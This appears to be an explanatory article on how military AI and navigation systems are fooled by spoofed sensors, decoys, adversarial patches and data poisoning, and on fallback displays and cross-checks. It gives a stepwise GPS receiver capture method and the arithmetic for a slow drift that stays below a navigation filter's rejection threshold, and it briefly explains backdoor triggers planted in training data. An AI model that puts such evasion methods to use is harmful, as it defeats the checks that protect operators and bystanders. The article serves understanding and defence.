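# Spoofed sensors and data in military AI systems, and fallback displays for when spoofing is suspected

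## What spoofing is and what a fallback display shows

Military forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, follow ships and aircraft, pick out targets in images and summarise incoming reports. These systems depend on outside inputs such as radar echoes, camera pictures, radio transmissions, satellite navigation signals and messages, many of which an enemy can falsify. Spoofing means feeding a system false input that it accepts as genuine. The practice is decades older than AI, but it now worries the people who buy AI systems. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, lists the detection of sensor spoofing among the concerns of American defence and intelligence leaders.

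A fallback display is a simpler screen used when someone suspects spoofing. It leaves out the AI's conclusions and shows either the sensors' own readings or instruments that do not depend on the suspect input. Whether a console should ever switch to it, and when, depends a good deal on what the enemy has falsified and where.

### From an approaching object to a word on a screen

Suppose an operator on a warship is watching a symbol move towards the centre of the screen. The AI has labelled the object "hostile" with 98 per cent confidence, based on data from a radar, an infrared camera, and a receiver that picks up transmissions from other craft. Another ship then reports that someone in the area is imitating the radar signals of enemy attack aircraft. The receiver's data may therefore be false and the object may be an airliner, but the label on the screen does not change.

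The chain that produces that label starts with the physical scene, here an aircraft with a certain shape and temperature and perhaps its own radar. An enemy can interfere at this point without any electronics, by painting a surface, hanging up reflectors or parking a dummy in the open. The sensors come next. A radar times the echoes of its own pulses, so a transmitter that records a pulse and sends it back after a short delay can make the radar detect an object that does not exist. The warship's receiver measures signals that others transmit, so a good imitation can fool it.

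Signal processing then turns measurements into detections. Software filters out noise, applies a threshold, and stores whatever is left as a bearing, a range and a speed. A false echo that clears the threshold is stored in the same form as a real one, without any oddity in the waveform that a radar engineer would have recognised.

An AI model assigns the detection or image a class, such as "attack aircraft" or "airliner", and a score. An enemy can cause errors by manipulating either the model's current input or the examples it learned from months earlier. Sensor fusion then combines several sensors' readings into one estimate. The result is a track, the system's running record of one detected object's position, course and identity. The display draws the track as a symbol and prints a word beside it.

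The operator at the end of the chain reads the word and may show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output as correct and stop looking for evidence against it.

Real designs differ in order and detail, but a scenario from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has nearly the same links. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a force that searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. AI systems examine all three streams, a fusion system weighs their detections, and people review the positive ones. The scenario assumes that people can look at only a small percentage of the streams themselves, so a human reviewer would probably never see an asset that the AI misses altogether.

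Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the enemy works from outside, by changing objects or signals. To alter pixels or data directly, the enemy would first have to break into the force's computer network, and an intruder with that access could do worse than fool a classifier. Civil researchers who study robotic vehicles make a similar assumption. *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) of attacks on self-driving cars, drones and automated guided vehicles, considers an attacker who can change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors but cannot install anything on the vehicle.

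Their survey shows that an error can appear far from where the false data came in, which complicates any fallback display. In one attack, the spoofer disturbs a vehicle's motion sensor. The camera, which the spoofer has not touched, then compensates for movement that is not happening and produces a blurred picture, and the recognition software misclassifies what is in it. A person who distrusted the label and turned to the camera's own picture would see the blur but no sign that the fault lay in another instrument.

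### The kinds of false input

People loosely call several techniques spoofing, and military writers often use "jamming" for both noise and deception. Distinguishing the techniques is useful because each acts on a different part of the chain.

Spoofing a sensor attacks the link between the scene and the signal processing. Xu and colleagues describe it as injecting fake data into a sensor, which passes the data to the functions that estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. In one of their examples, a spoofer adds false points to the data from a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car's software detects an obstacle that is not there, and the car brakes hard on a motorway. False satellite navigation signals similarly distort the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Spoofing can also happen at a later stage of processing, where a system accepts position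 broadcasts or written reports from others without checking who sent them.

Jamming attacks the same link as sensor spoofing but leaves nothing usable behind. It drowns out the signal, so that the receiver gets noise.

A decoy is a physical object made to look like a real target to a sensor. Because the deception is in the scene itself, every later link in the chain may work perfectly and still produce the wrong answer. Decoys can also wear out the people at the end of the chain. In the RAND scenario, each detection takes a reviewer's time, and a large number of false ones would overwhelm the reviewers, at least until their side gave up on the AI.

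An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make an image-recognition model err. The camera records the pattern accurately, and the error occurs in the model. The designer uses the target model or a substitute to work out which changes to an image push the model's answer furthest from the truth. A person looking at the same picture sees an object with a colourful sticker on it.

Data poisoning attacks a model during training, before anyone uses it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In a variant called a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training examples and later shows the finished model the same pattern, which triggers the error the attacker prepared. Without the pattern, the model may behave normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the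 fault.

### Why the operator may notice nothing

NIST separates attacks on a model's availability, which keep users from getting timely and reliable service, from attacks on its integrity, which make the model produce the answers the attacker wants. The same distinction applies to sensors. Jamming attacks availability, and the operator can see the effect: a jammed radar fills part of the screen with clutter, and a jammed navigation receiver shows that it has lost its signal. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their survey partly because it is generally easy to detect. Jamming also gives the attacker less control, since blocking a reading doesn't let the attacker choose what it will be.

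During spoofing, the radar still processes echoes, the model still classifies its input, and the console shows no fault. The confidence score does not help much either, because in a typical classifier it measures how well an input fits one learned class compared with the others, not whether the input is genuine. A good imitation fits well, and even a poor one can. In research from 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune obtained high-confidence predictions from image classifiers for pictures that people could not recognise as anything. The enemy built the transmission to match a known type of radar, so the 98 per cent on the warship's console reflects how well it matches, along with the input from two other sensors.

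Zhang and colleagues estimate that once a side has detected an attack on its military AI, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, getting a software update to the equipment takes hours, and retraining personnel takes weeks. They give no figure for how long detection takes, saying that it is highly variable and depends on luck, how often spot checks are made, or statistical alerts.

### What the AI adds to an old problem

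Armies have always deceived each other's observers, but David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in IEEE Spectrum that AI systems make a new type of error. Researchers had made a classifier mistake a toy turtle for a rifle, an error that no ordinary deception would lead an intelligence officer to make. People can usually spot such a trick at once if they look at the picture, but Danks doubted that they would always get the chance. There may be no time to look, and some systems do part of the computing on the sensor itself and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it.

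A person and a model can hear different things in the same recording. Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of the sentence "we plan on retreating" so that a speech-recognition system transcribed it as "continue forward", although the altered clip sounded the same as the original to a listener. This attack needs full knowledge of the target model and does not work reliably over the air, so its military use is doubtful for now. But in such a case, an operator with access to the raw data, meaning the sensor's own reading before the AI has labelled it or fused it with others, would notice the error immediately. With false radar signals, the raw data are false too. According to the same study, a transmitter can add false information anywhere in a radar picture and might deceive both the AI and the human analyst.

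The AI also turns several doubtful readings into one clean word. The warship's label can serve as a worked example, with invented figures. Suppose that the radar data alone suggest a 40 per cent chance that the object is hostile, the camera 45 per cent, and the receiver, which has picked up the imitation, 99 per cent. A simple fusion rule starts from even odds, treats the three sensors as independent and multiplies their odds:

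(0.40 / 0.60) × (0.45 / 0.55) × (0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 54

Odds of 54 to 1 are a probability of about 98 per cent. Data from two sensors slightly favoured "not hostile", but one false input from the receiver outweighed them both, and the screen does not show the disagreement. Without the receiver, the odds fall to about 0.55 to 1, or 35 per cent.

A majority vote among the sensors would have rejected "hostile" here, two to one. Fusion is a reasonable defence in many cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed patch on a target would not fool a radar or a system that intercepts signals. A cross-check uses this idea by comparing two sources that one attack is unlikely to falsify together. But Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on a vote alone, citing a civil accident that involved no attacker. In March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system struck and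 killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a vote would have given the wrong answer. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of her earlier movement. An observer might have taken the repeated changes as a sign that something was wrong.

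### Three degrees of fallback

A fallback usually follows a spoofing alert, a warning from the system that an input may be false. Horvitz and colleagues advised national security agencies to look for technology that can detect attacks, notify operators, and tolerate attacks. An alert can be mistaken. A person may also suspect spoofing, as happened on the warship. In either case, the console can respond more or less drastically.

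| What the console does | What the warship's operator then sees | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a warning beside the AI's output | "Hostile, 98 per cent", with a note that the intercepted transmission may be false | Nothing |
| Removes the suspect source only | The same track, recalculated from radar and camera as "unknown", with a 35 per cent chance of being hostile | The receiver's contribution |
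| Removes all AI output | Radar echoes, the infrared picture, and a line showing the direction of the transmission | Labels, fused tracks, scores and advice |

A warning costs the least to build but leaves the most work to the operator, who has to guess how far the 98 per cent figure would fall without the receiver. Removing one source gives the operator a recalculated figure, but this works only if somebody has identified the right source and the software can also undo that source's earlier contributions to the track. If the false input has spread, as in the attack on the vehicle's motion sensor, removing one source may not be enough. Removing all AI output works only if the raw data still exist and can reach the console. Even this display depends on computing, because the radar's filters and thresholds determine which echoes appear on it.

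The case for falling back is that a label based on false input can look exactly like a correct one and lead an operator to fire on the wrong object or ignore the right one. A basic display removes the label and lets the operator compare readings that the enemy may not have been able to falsify all at once. The main objections are that it also removes the AI's correct conclusions when the operator may have too little time or practice to work without them, and that an enemy who learns what triggers the switch can cause it at will.

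## Drones steered by false satellite navigation signals

A drone's autopilot needs an estimate of the drone's position to follow a route or hover, and on most drones that estimate depends on satellite signals. Any onboard AI that plans routes or locates targets uses the same estimate. In June 2012, engineers from the University of Texas at Austin transmitted false satellite signals to a small helicopter drone and made it dive towards the desert. The drone was a civilian model with a conventional autopilot, and many military receivers are better protected. But the team published its method in detail, and it would also work on a military drone that relies on civil signals.

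### The test at White Sands

The team imitated signals from the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the United States runs for military and civil users. The military signals are encrypted. The civil signals have a published format and contain nothing that proves where they came from. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives a month after the test. He compared the civil signals to Monopoly money because they have a detailed structure but no protection against counterfeiting.

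Humphreys' laboratory asked the Department of Homeland Security in February whether someone could hijack a drone by spoofing GPS. The department was preparing live tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and let the team take part if it brought its own equipment and drone. The team chose a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone of a type that police forces used. It was about five feet long and cost $80,000. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the team left the drone as the manufacturer sold it.

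The Hornet Mini carried a civil GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer (which works as a compass) and an inertial measurement unit (which senses acceleration and rotation). An extended Kalman filter, a common type of sensor fusion program, combined their readings. This kind of filter predicts the drone's next position and speed from its last estimate and a model of how the drone moves. It then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to readings that are normally more precise.

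On 19 June the ground controller ordered the drone to hover 50 or 60 feet up (the team's accounts differ). The spoofer was on a hilltop 620 metres away. Its signals captured the drone's GPS receiver and then indicated that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot descended to return to its assigned height. A safety pilot took manual control when the drone was about 10 feet above the ground and prevented a crash.

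The spoofing worked even though the spoofer could not affect the drone's altimeter and the filter ignored the height that GPS reported. Shepard and his co-authors found that the filter still used the vertical speed from GPS in its model of the drone's motion to predict the next height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. The false climb pushed the estimated height up faster than the altimeter readings could bring it down.

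The altimeter's readings must have been falling while the GPS receiver reported a climb. The filter's single figure for height concealed this contradiction, but a screen showing both readings side by side would have revealed it. An operator would still have needed to notice it before the drone had fallen some 40 or 50 feet. The safety pilot had the advantage of knowing that an attack was coming.

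The team concluded that it had hijacked a fairly sophisticated drone and briefly controlled it in three dimensions. Steering the drone was hard, though they could easily make it crash. Once the receiver follows false signals, the autopilot can no longer measure the effect of its own manoeuvres, so the spoofer's operator has to do the steering. The operator must therefore know the drone's true position to within a few metres at every moment, which in practice means tracking it with radar or a laser system.

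AUVSI, the drone industry's association, used this difficulty to play down the result. In a statement to the same House subcommittee, it pointed out that the target had been hovering low in a controlled experiment with minimal safeguards, and that the team had needed four years to develop its software. These are fair objections to the idea that anyone could steer a passing drone, but causing a crash is much easier. Humphreys estimated that the spoofer's parts cost between $1,000 and $2,000 and that more than 100 university researchers could build one from scratch within a year.

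### How a false signal takes over a receiver

Each GPS satellite transmits a known code, a long sequence that resembles noise. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming signal. The size of the shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, and the arrival times from four satellites are enough to work out the receiver's position and correct its clock. The receiver's tracking loop then keeps the copy aligned as the drone and satellites move.

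A crude attack jams the receiver until it loses the satellites, then sends stronger false signals when the receiver starts searching again. An attacker can also rebroadcast real signals at higher power, but according to GPS World, the reported position is then likely to jump, which may alert the user. The Texas spoofer avoided both the loss of signal and the jump. Psiaki and Humphreys describe its method in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* using two quantities for each satellite: the signal's strength at the victim's antenna, A, and its delay, τ. The false signal's strength and delay are Aₛ and τₛ.

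1. The spoofer transmits a false signal with the same delay as the true one (τₛ = τ) but almost no power (Aₛ ≈ 0). The receiver does not react.
2. It raises the power until Aₛ is greater than A. The tracking loop now follows the false signal, but the reported position has not changed because the delays still match.
3. It moves τₛ gradually away from τ. The tracking loop moves with it, and the reported position starts to drift.

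To line up the two signals in the first step, the spoofer has to receive the real satellite signals itself and know where the victim's antenna is. Shepard and colleagues count a receiver as completely captured when each false signal is ten times as powerful as the true one or offset from it by 2 microseconds, the time a radio signal takes to travel about 600 metres.

The spoofer does this for all the satellites in view at once, choosing delays that all correspond to a single false position. The Hornet Mini's receiver had a standard safeguard, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which compares the signals from five or more satellites and discards any that do not fit the rest. Humphreys told the U.S. House of Representatives that this safeguard was useless here because the false signals were all consistent with one another.

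### The filter's own check, and how a slow drift passes it

The navigation filter offers a second chance to catch the attack, since it has its own prediction of where the drone should be. The usual test takes the difference r between the GPS reading and the prediction, and compares r² with S, the variance expected of r when nothing is wrong. The filter rejects the reading if

r² / S > threshold.

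*Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), a paper on drones that lose GPS, describes this kind of test as a widely used way to tell an attack from ordinary sensor noise.

As an illustration, with figures that are not the Hornet Mini's, suppose a drone is hovering and only its position along one line matters. The predicted position and the GPS reading each have a standard deviation of 5 metres, so S = 5² + 5² = 50 m². A threshold of 10.8 rejects about one genuine reading in a thousand. The largest difference between prediction and reading that passes is √(10.8 × 50), or about 23 metres.

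A spoofer that shifts the position by 500 metres at once produces r² / S = 5,000, and the filter rejects the reading. If the spoofer instead shifts the position by only 1 metre with each update, the difference between reading and prediction stays small. The filter gives the prediction and the reading equal weight, so it moves its estimate halfway towards each reading it accepts. The first false reading differs from the prediction by 1 metre, and half a metre remains after the correction. The next reading adds another metre, so the difference grows to 1.5 metres, then to 1.75. It approaches 2 metres but never exceeds it, because the estimate moves along with the false signal.

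| False shift | Difference r | r² / S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m at once | 500 m | 5,000 | Rejected |
| 12 m per update | Rises towards 24 m | Rises towards 11.5 | Rejected after several updates |
| 1 m per update | Settles near 2 m | 0.08 | Accepted |
| 0.1 m per update | Settles near 0.2 m | 0.0008 | Accepted |

After 500 updates at 1 metre each, the estimate is almost 500 metres off, with no readings rejected. The example leaves out random errors and the other sensors. A real drone would also fly the opposite way to correct the apparent drift, and good inertial sensors would register that movement.

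A better test would combine the differences between readings and predictions over many updates, because ordinary errors fall on both sides of the prediction and largely cancel out, while a steady 2-metre difference does not. In the illustration, the average difference over n readings has an expected variance of S / n, so a drift of 1 metre per update crosses the same threshold after about 135 updates, when the position is 135 metres off. With a drift of 0.1 metres per update, detection takes 13,500 updates, and the error reaches 1,350 metres. A spoofer can therefore cause a larger error before detection by using a slower drift, if the flight lasts long enough. At five updates a second, 13,500 updates take 45 minutes, but the Hornet Mini could fly for only about 20 minutes.

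*A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) describes a simulation in which such a cumulative test detected spoofing. But the simulated attack added a constant false offset, which is easier to detect than a slow drift. The Texas team's paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, treats covert attacks as a separate strategy and warns that a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising alarms.

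*Towards Resilient UAV* explains that a reading that passes the test means only that there is too little evidence of an attack. The absence of a warning therefore doesn't show an operator that the GPS signal is genuine, and a green "GPS OK" light based on the test would overstate the result.

### The drone that Iran captured in 2011

The Texas team had become interested in drones after the United States lost one over Iran, an RQ-170 Sentinel stealth surveillance aircraft that the CIA was operating. Iran announced the capture on 4 December 2011 and showed the aircraft, nearly intact, on television a few days later. According to the Associated Press, President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for it back. Iran clearly had the drone, but how it got the drone is disputed.

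The spoofing story comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, whose main source was an unnamed engineer said to be working on the captured aircraft. By his account, Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communication links, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the drone's underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

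American officials blamed a malfunction. A Pentagon spokesman said nothing indicated "hostile activity of any kind", ABC News reported. After a ten-week review, a former intelligence official told Fox News that investigators thought one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending bad information to its operator. The Iran Times, citing Fox News, quoted an unnamed congressional official who ruled out Iranian interference, but added that the review had failed to reproduce the fault.

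Neither version rests on evidence that outsiders can check. One technical weakness in the Iranian claim is that the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which a spoofer cannot readily forge. Humphreys did not believe the claim, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by his university's wireless research group. Some American engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors. Iran could have got round the encryption by jamming the military signals and spoofing the civil ones, if the drone was programmed to switch to civil GPS when it lost the military service. Shepard and colleagues mention this as other experts' conjecture, and call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". Their test showed that spoofing can bring down a drone that uses civil GPS, which makes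 the Iranian account easier to imagine but does not confirm it.

Both sides agreed that the drone had an automatic response to a lost link. Dawn reported that the RQ-170 was programmed to return to base if it lost its link, and that American officials gave this as a main reason to suspect a malfunction, since a working drone would have returned. In the engineer's story, the same feature made the capture possible. Such a routine assumes that the drone's navigation still works, as Wesson and Humphreys (2013) point out. An enemy who can both jam the link and spoof the drone's position can trigger the return by jamming, then misdirect the drone by spoofing.

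### Defences and what they leave open

Encryption is the strongest barrier to forgery because a spoofer without the secret key cannot predict the code of a military GPS signal, and so cannot prepare a matching false one. According to AUVSI's statement, the Pentagon has required receivers that use these encrypted signals on newly acquired drones since October 2006. But Psiaki and Humphreys note that an attacker can record encrypted signals and rebroadcast them at higher power without understanding them. If the attacker records with one antenna, the victim's receiver reports that antenna's position. Using several antennas and a separate delay for each satellite, the attacker could in principle produce any false position, though the replayed signals always arrive later than the real ones. Encryption also does not prevent jamming.

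Civil users would need a way to verify signals that remain open to everyone. One 2012 proposal would add a digital signature to the data each satellite sends, and another would insert short, unpredictable stretches into the signal's code. Humphreys warned that a receiver working alone might have to wait up to five minutes between checks on any one signal, or about 30 seconds between checks with ten satellites in view. Aviation requires a warning within two seconds. When Psiaki and Humphreys surveyed the field a few years later, they knew of no civil receiver on sale that could defend against the most advanced attacks.

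Inertial sensors receive no outside signal, so a false transmission cannot reach them directly. But their errors accumulate, and many navigation systems use GPS to correct them, so a slow spoofing attack can mislead the system through those corrections. The sensors help reveal spoofing only if the software compares their data with the GPS data. Humphreys estimated for the U.S. House of Representatives that a spoofer could add a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared to a small drone's position data before a comparison with its cheap inertial sensors revealed it. For a larger aircraft with better sensors, the limit might be 0.1. Over one minute, these accelerations would produce position errors of 900 metres and 180 metres, respectively.

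Other defences examine the radio signal. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while one spoofer sends all its signals from the same place, so an antenna system that can tell directions apart can provide good evidence of spoofing. Mark Psiaki's team at Cornell University tested a single-antenna version of this idea at White Sands. Humphreys reported that it detected every spoofing trial in which the Cornell team used it, without false alarms. He expected a receiver with this protection to cost several times as much as an ordinary one. An attacker could respond with several transmitters, each aimed at a different antenna on the victim, but Psiaki and Humphreys thought this practical only where the victim cooperates, as when a fishing crew falsifies its own tracker.

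A simple power meter would also have detected the White Sands attack, since the team made its false signals at least ten times as strong as the real ones. It would probably miss false signals that were only slightly stronger than the real ones.

Cameras let a drone estimate its position from the ground below, without satellites. Inside GNSS describes a small drone that flew at White Sands in 2021 while the organisers disrupted satellite navigation. Its filter combined data from other sensors to estimate the drone's movement, and the researchers list vision among the methods suited to this, along with stray radio signals and variations in the Earth's magnetic field. Cameras are cheap and a false GPS signal cannot alter what they show, but cloud blocks their view, and open water or uniform desert offers few landmarks. People can also compare a drone's video with its position on a map.

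Detecting spoofing helps only if the drone has a workable way to respond. Shepard and colleagues recommended that larger civil drones have navigation that withstands or detects spoofing, and a mode for flying without GPS. On the Hornet Mini, such a mode could have used the altimeter to hold the drone's height once the filter discarded the GPS speed. It would not have held the horizontal position for long, because cheap inertial sensors drift.

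An accident in South Korea a month before the White Sands test shows that operators can struggle even when the satellite signal is obviously lost. Wesson and Humphreys report that North Korean jamming most likely started the events that led operators to lose control of a 150-kilogram reconnaissance drone. The drone crashed into its own control station, killing an engineer and wounding two operators. The operators had also made mistakes. Rejecting a suspect signal removes the false position, but someone still has to fly the aircraft using the remaining sources of information.

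### Diverted drones in 2026

Spoofing is now a routine part of the war in Ukraine, and its effects reach neighbouring countries. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reports that Lithuania accuses Russia of using false GPS signals to send Ukrainian attack drones into NATO airspace. Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, and said their effects reached up to 450 kilometres. Livingstone places transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland.

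It is easier to establish that the drones arrived than why. On 7 May one struck an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. The next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters and closed the airport. Both the count of transmitters and the explanation for the drones' arrival come from Lithuania, which supports Ukraine and has reason to blame Russia.

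It is also unclear how much control Russia has over where the drones go. Throwing a drone off course is much easier than guiding it to a chosen place, as the Texas team found with a drone hovering 620 metres away. Humphreys put the range of a spoofer like his at several tens of kilometres, because it has to receive nearly the same satellites as its target. A transmitter that affects receivers 450 kilometres away therefore probably uses a cruder method that does not align its signals to each drone. That method could still send a drone into Latvia by accident, especially if the drone's software does not reject sudden jumps or if jamming leaves it with only drifting inertial sensors.

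Armed forces can respond to spoofing by relying less on outside signals, which Federico Mantellassi of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) calls one of the main justifications for adding AI to weapons. In an interview reported in Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, he explained that where jamming and spoofing cut off a drone's radio link, the military relies on AI to navigate, select targets and sometimes attack them. Such a drone can ignore false satellite signals if it navigates by camera, but it then depends on image recognition, which an enemy can deceive with patterns and decoys. Without a radio link, no operator is watching a screen, so any fallback has to be part of the drone's own software. Its designers must decide before take-off whether it should turn back, land or carry on when its sensors disagree.

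## False ship positions and a ship's AI that cross-checks its sensors

Most large ships on international voyages must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio set that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. Crews use the broadcasts to avoid collisions, and navies, traders and journalists use them to track shipping. An AIS message contains no proof of who sent it. The position in it normally comes from the ship's satellite receiver, so it can be wrong even when the crew is honest. A false message can make a ship appear on the screen with a real name, a length and a destination, and software that combines AIS with radar may treat it as another sensor reading.

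### Warships that were somewhere else

In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish navy vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish Navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, published by Global Fishing Watch, identifies a pattern in these messages that ordinary ones lack and reports the results of searching a worldwide database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

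Bergman compared the tracks of 15 vessels with satellite pictures taken at the same time. Some of the pictures came from radar satellites, which can image ships through cloud and reliably detect those longer than 50 metres. He found no ship at any of the false positions. When the same vessels were transmitting AIS normally, the pictures showed a ship at the reported position every time, so the satellites probably hadn't missed ships at the false positions. One false track put the 100-metre American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea. The picture showed two trawlers nearby, each about a third of that length, but no survey ship.

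Some of the false tracks could have caused trouble between governments. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea, but both ships were docked in Odessa, according to witnesses and a live webcam. Four days later, the Defender did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they fired warning shots. Bergman warned that a false track could be used to justify an attack.

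Bergman could not say who had made the tracks. They reached the database only through shore stations, never by satellite, and some of those stations were too far away to have received a signal from the position shown, so the forger may have fed data into the tracking networks without transmitting anything near a ship. Bergman thought collision avoidance at sea was not directly affected, but anyone on land who relied on the commercial data would have seen a fleet that was not there.

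### A yacht led off course

AIS positions can also be wrong because the ship's own GPS receiver is following false signals. Todd Humphreys' group, which had brought down the drone at White Sands, tested such an attack in June 2013 on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing about 30 miles off Italy, with the agreement of its captain and crew. Bhatti and Humphreys describe the test in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. A spoofer on the upper deck aimed false signals at the GPS antennas above the bridge.

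The false position drifted sideways from the planned line at half a metre per second. It looked to the crew as if a current was carrying the yacht off course, so they steered back, and each correction took the yacht further from the planned line. At 15 knots, moving sideways at that speed takes a heading change of less than four degrees. Once the yacht was 200 metres off, the team increased the drift to 2 metres per second. At 700 metres the team stopped the drift, leaving the yacht on a course parallel to the planned one. The electronic chart showed a straight line and no alarm sounded, according to the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas.

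Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector that compared GPS with dead reckoning, an estimate of position from heading and speed. It used much the same consistency test as a drone's navigation filter. The detector missed the slow stage because ocean currents can cause a similar drift. In four out of five runs, it caught the fast stage before the yacht was 700 metres off. The runs differed only in when the tests took place.

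Humphreys explained in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* that a ship is easier than a small drone to steer by spoofing because the attacker can follow the ship's true position on ordinary radar. He said the attack would have worked from miles away, though the team did not try that.

The crew could have used the yacht's radar to detect the attack if they had been closer to shore, where they could compare echoes from the coast with the chart. Bhatti and Humphreys found this check promising but little used. Tides change the shoreline, charts are imprecise, and the radar image and chart often line up badly even when nothing is wrong.

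### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Interference on a far larger scale began after the United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. An analysis by Starboard Maritime Intelligence, cited in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation problems*, found that at least 1,000 civilian ships had navigation problems within days. Iran was the obvious suspect, but according to the article, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also be interfering with signals, which could make satellite-guided weapons less accurate.

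On 10 March, AIS falsely showed ships off the Emirates sailing in straight lines towards the strait. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant shipping, listed more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the area within 24 hours. An EU maritime security centre urged crews to rely more on radar and on what they could see, but warned that the disruption had also affected radar.

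The interference continued. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the strait in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Britain's coastguard agency told shipping companies to make sure their crews could navigate without GPS. By August, reports of interference had fallen below their March peak. UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, judged physical attacks the greater concern in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026).

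AIS also missed real ships, since UKMTO's traffic counts leave out vessels that sail with their transmitters off. In late September, JMIC (2026) noted that tracking data showed fewer than ten ships crossing the strait in each direction, while a US Navy office counted about 30 crossings a day.

On 22 November, a supertanker called the Khat Shekan appeared on tracking sites, and by the next day it had apparently sailed past the American blockade. Analysts quoted in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) thought the position was very likely false and the ship might not exist. It had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for life, and no record of earlier voyages. Several other tracking services did not show it. These checks worked because the forger had invented a ship without a history, but smugglers of Iranian oil have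 often used the identities of scrapped tankers, which have real histories.

### How the Plymouth system compares sensors

A more direct way to check a doubtful ship is to look for its radar echo. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, automated this comparison using data from the Bauza, an uncrewed civilian research boat at the University of Plymouth. Their system is meant to help a person on shore who supervises such a boat. They call the method Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), and it works as follows:

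1. The software combines the camera view, the radar screen and the AIS display into one image.
2. Three image-recognition models, one for each source, search the image. For each contact, a model gives a class, a position in the image and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The first check asks whether another source has a matching contact where one should exist. A large ship within radar range, for instance, should produce an echo.
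4. The second check asks whether the positions agree. A geometric formula converts a radar position into the expected place in the camera picture and allows for some error.
5. The third check compares the ship's length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. A small classifier, trained on such pairs, judges whether they could belong to the same vessel.

Each check adds a fixed amount to the contact's confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. With C₀ as the model's original confidence, the final score is

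C = C₀ ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃,

cut off at 0 and 1. The developer chooses the three amounts; Walter and colleagues mention 0.3 as a possible bonus. A contact with a poor score stays on the operator's screen. The score also isn't a probability, since nothing ties the size of the adjustments to how often a failed check turns out to mean an attack.

The experiments use the same three models without the checks as a baseline. This comparison shows how much the checks add, but the baseline is weak because each model works alone. The experiments did not also test an ordinary fusion system without the security checks.

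### The four experiments

Walter and colleagues measured performance by the mean squared error, which they call the loss; lower is better. The correct confidence is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one, so a false contact with a confidence of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49.

| Test | Baseline loss | DFCR loss | Best alternative defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | None |
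| Altered pixels | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch attack on the camera model | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (training on patches) |
| 1 false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | None |
| 3 false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | None |
| 5 false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | None |

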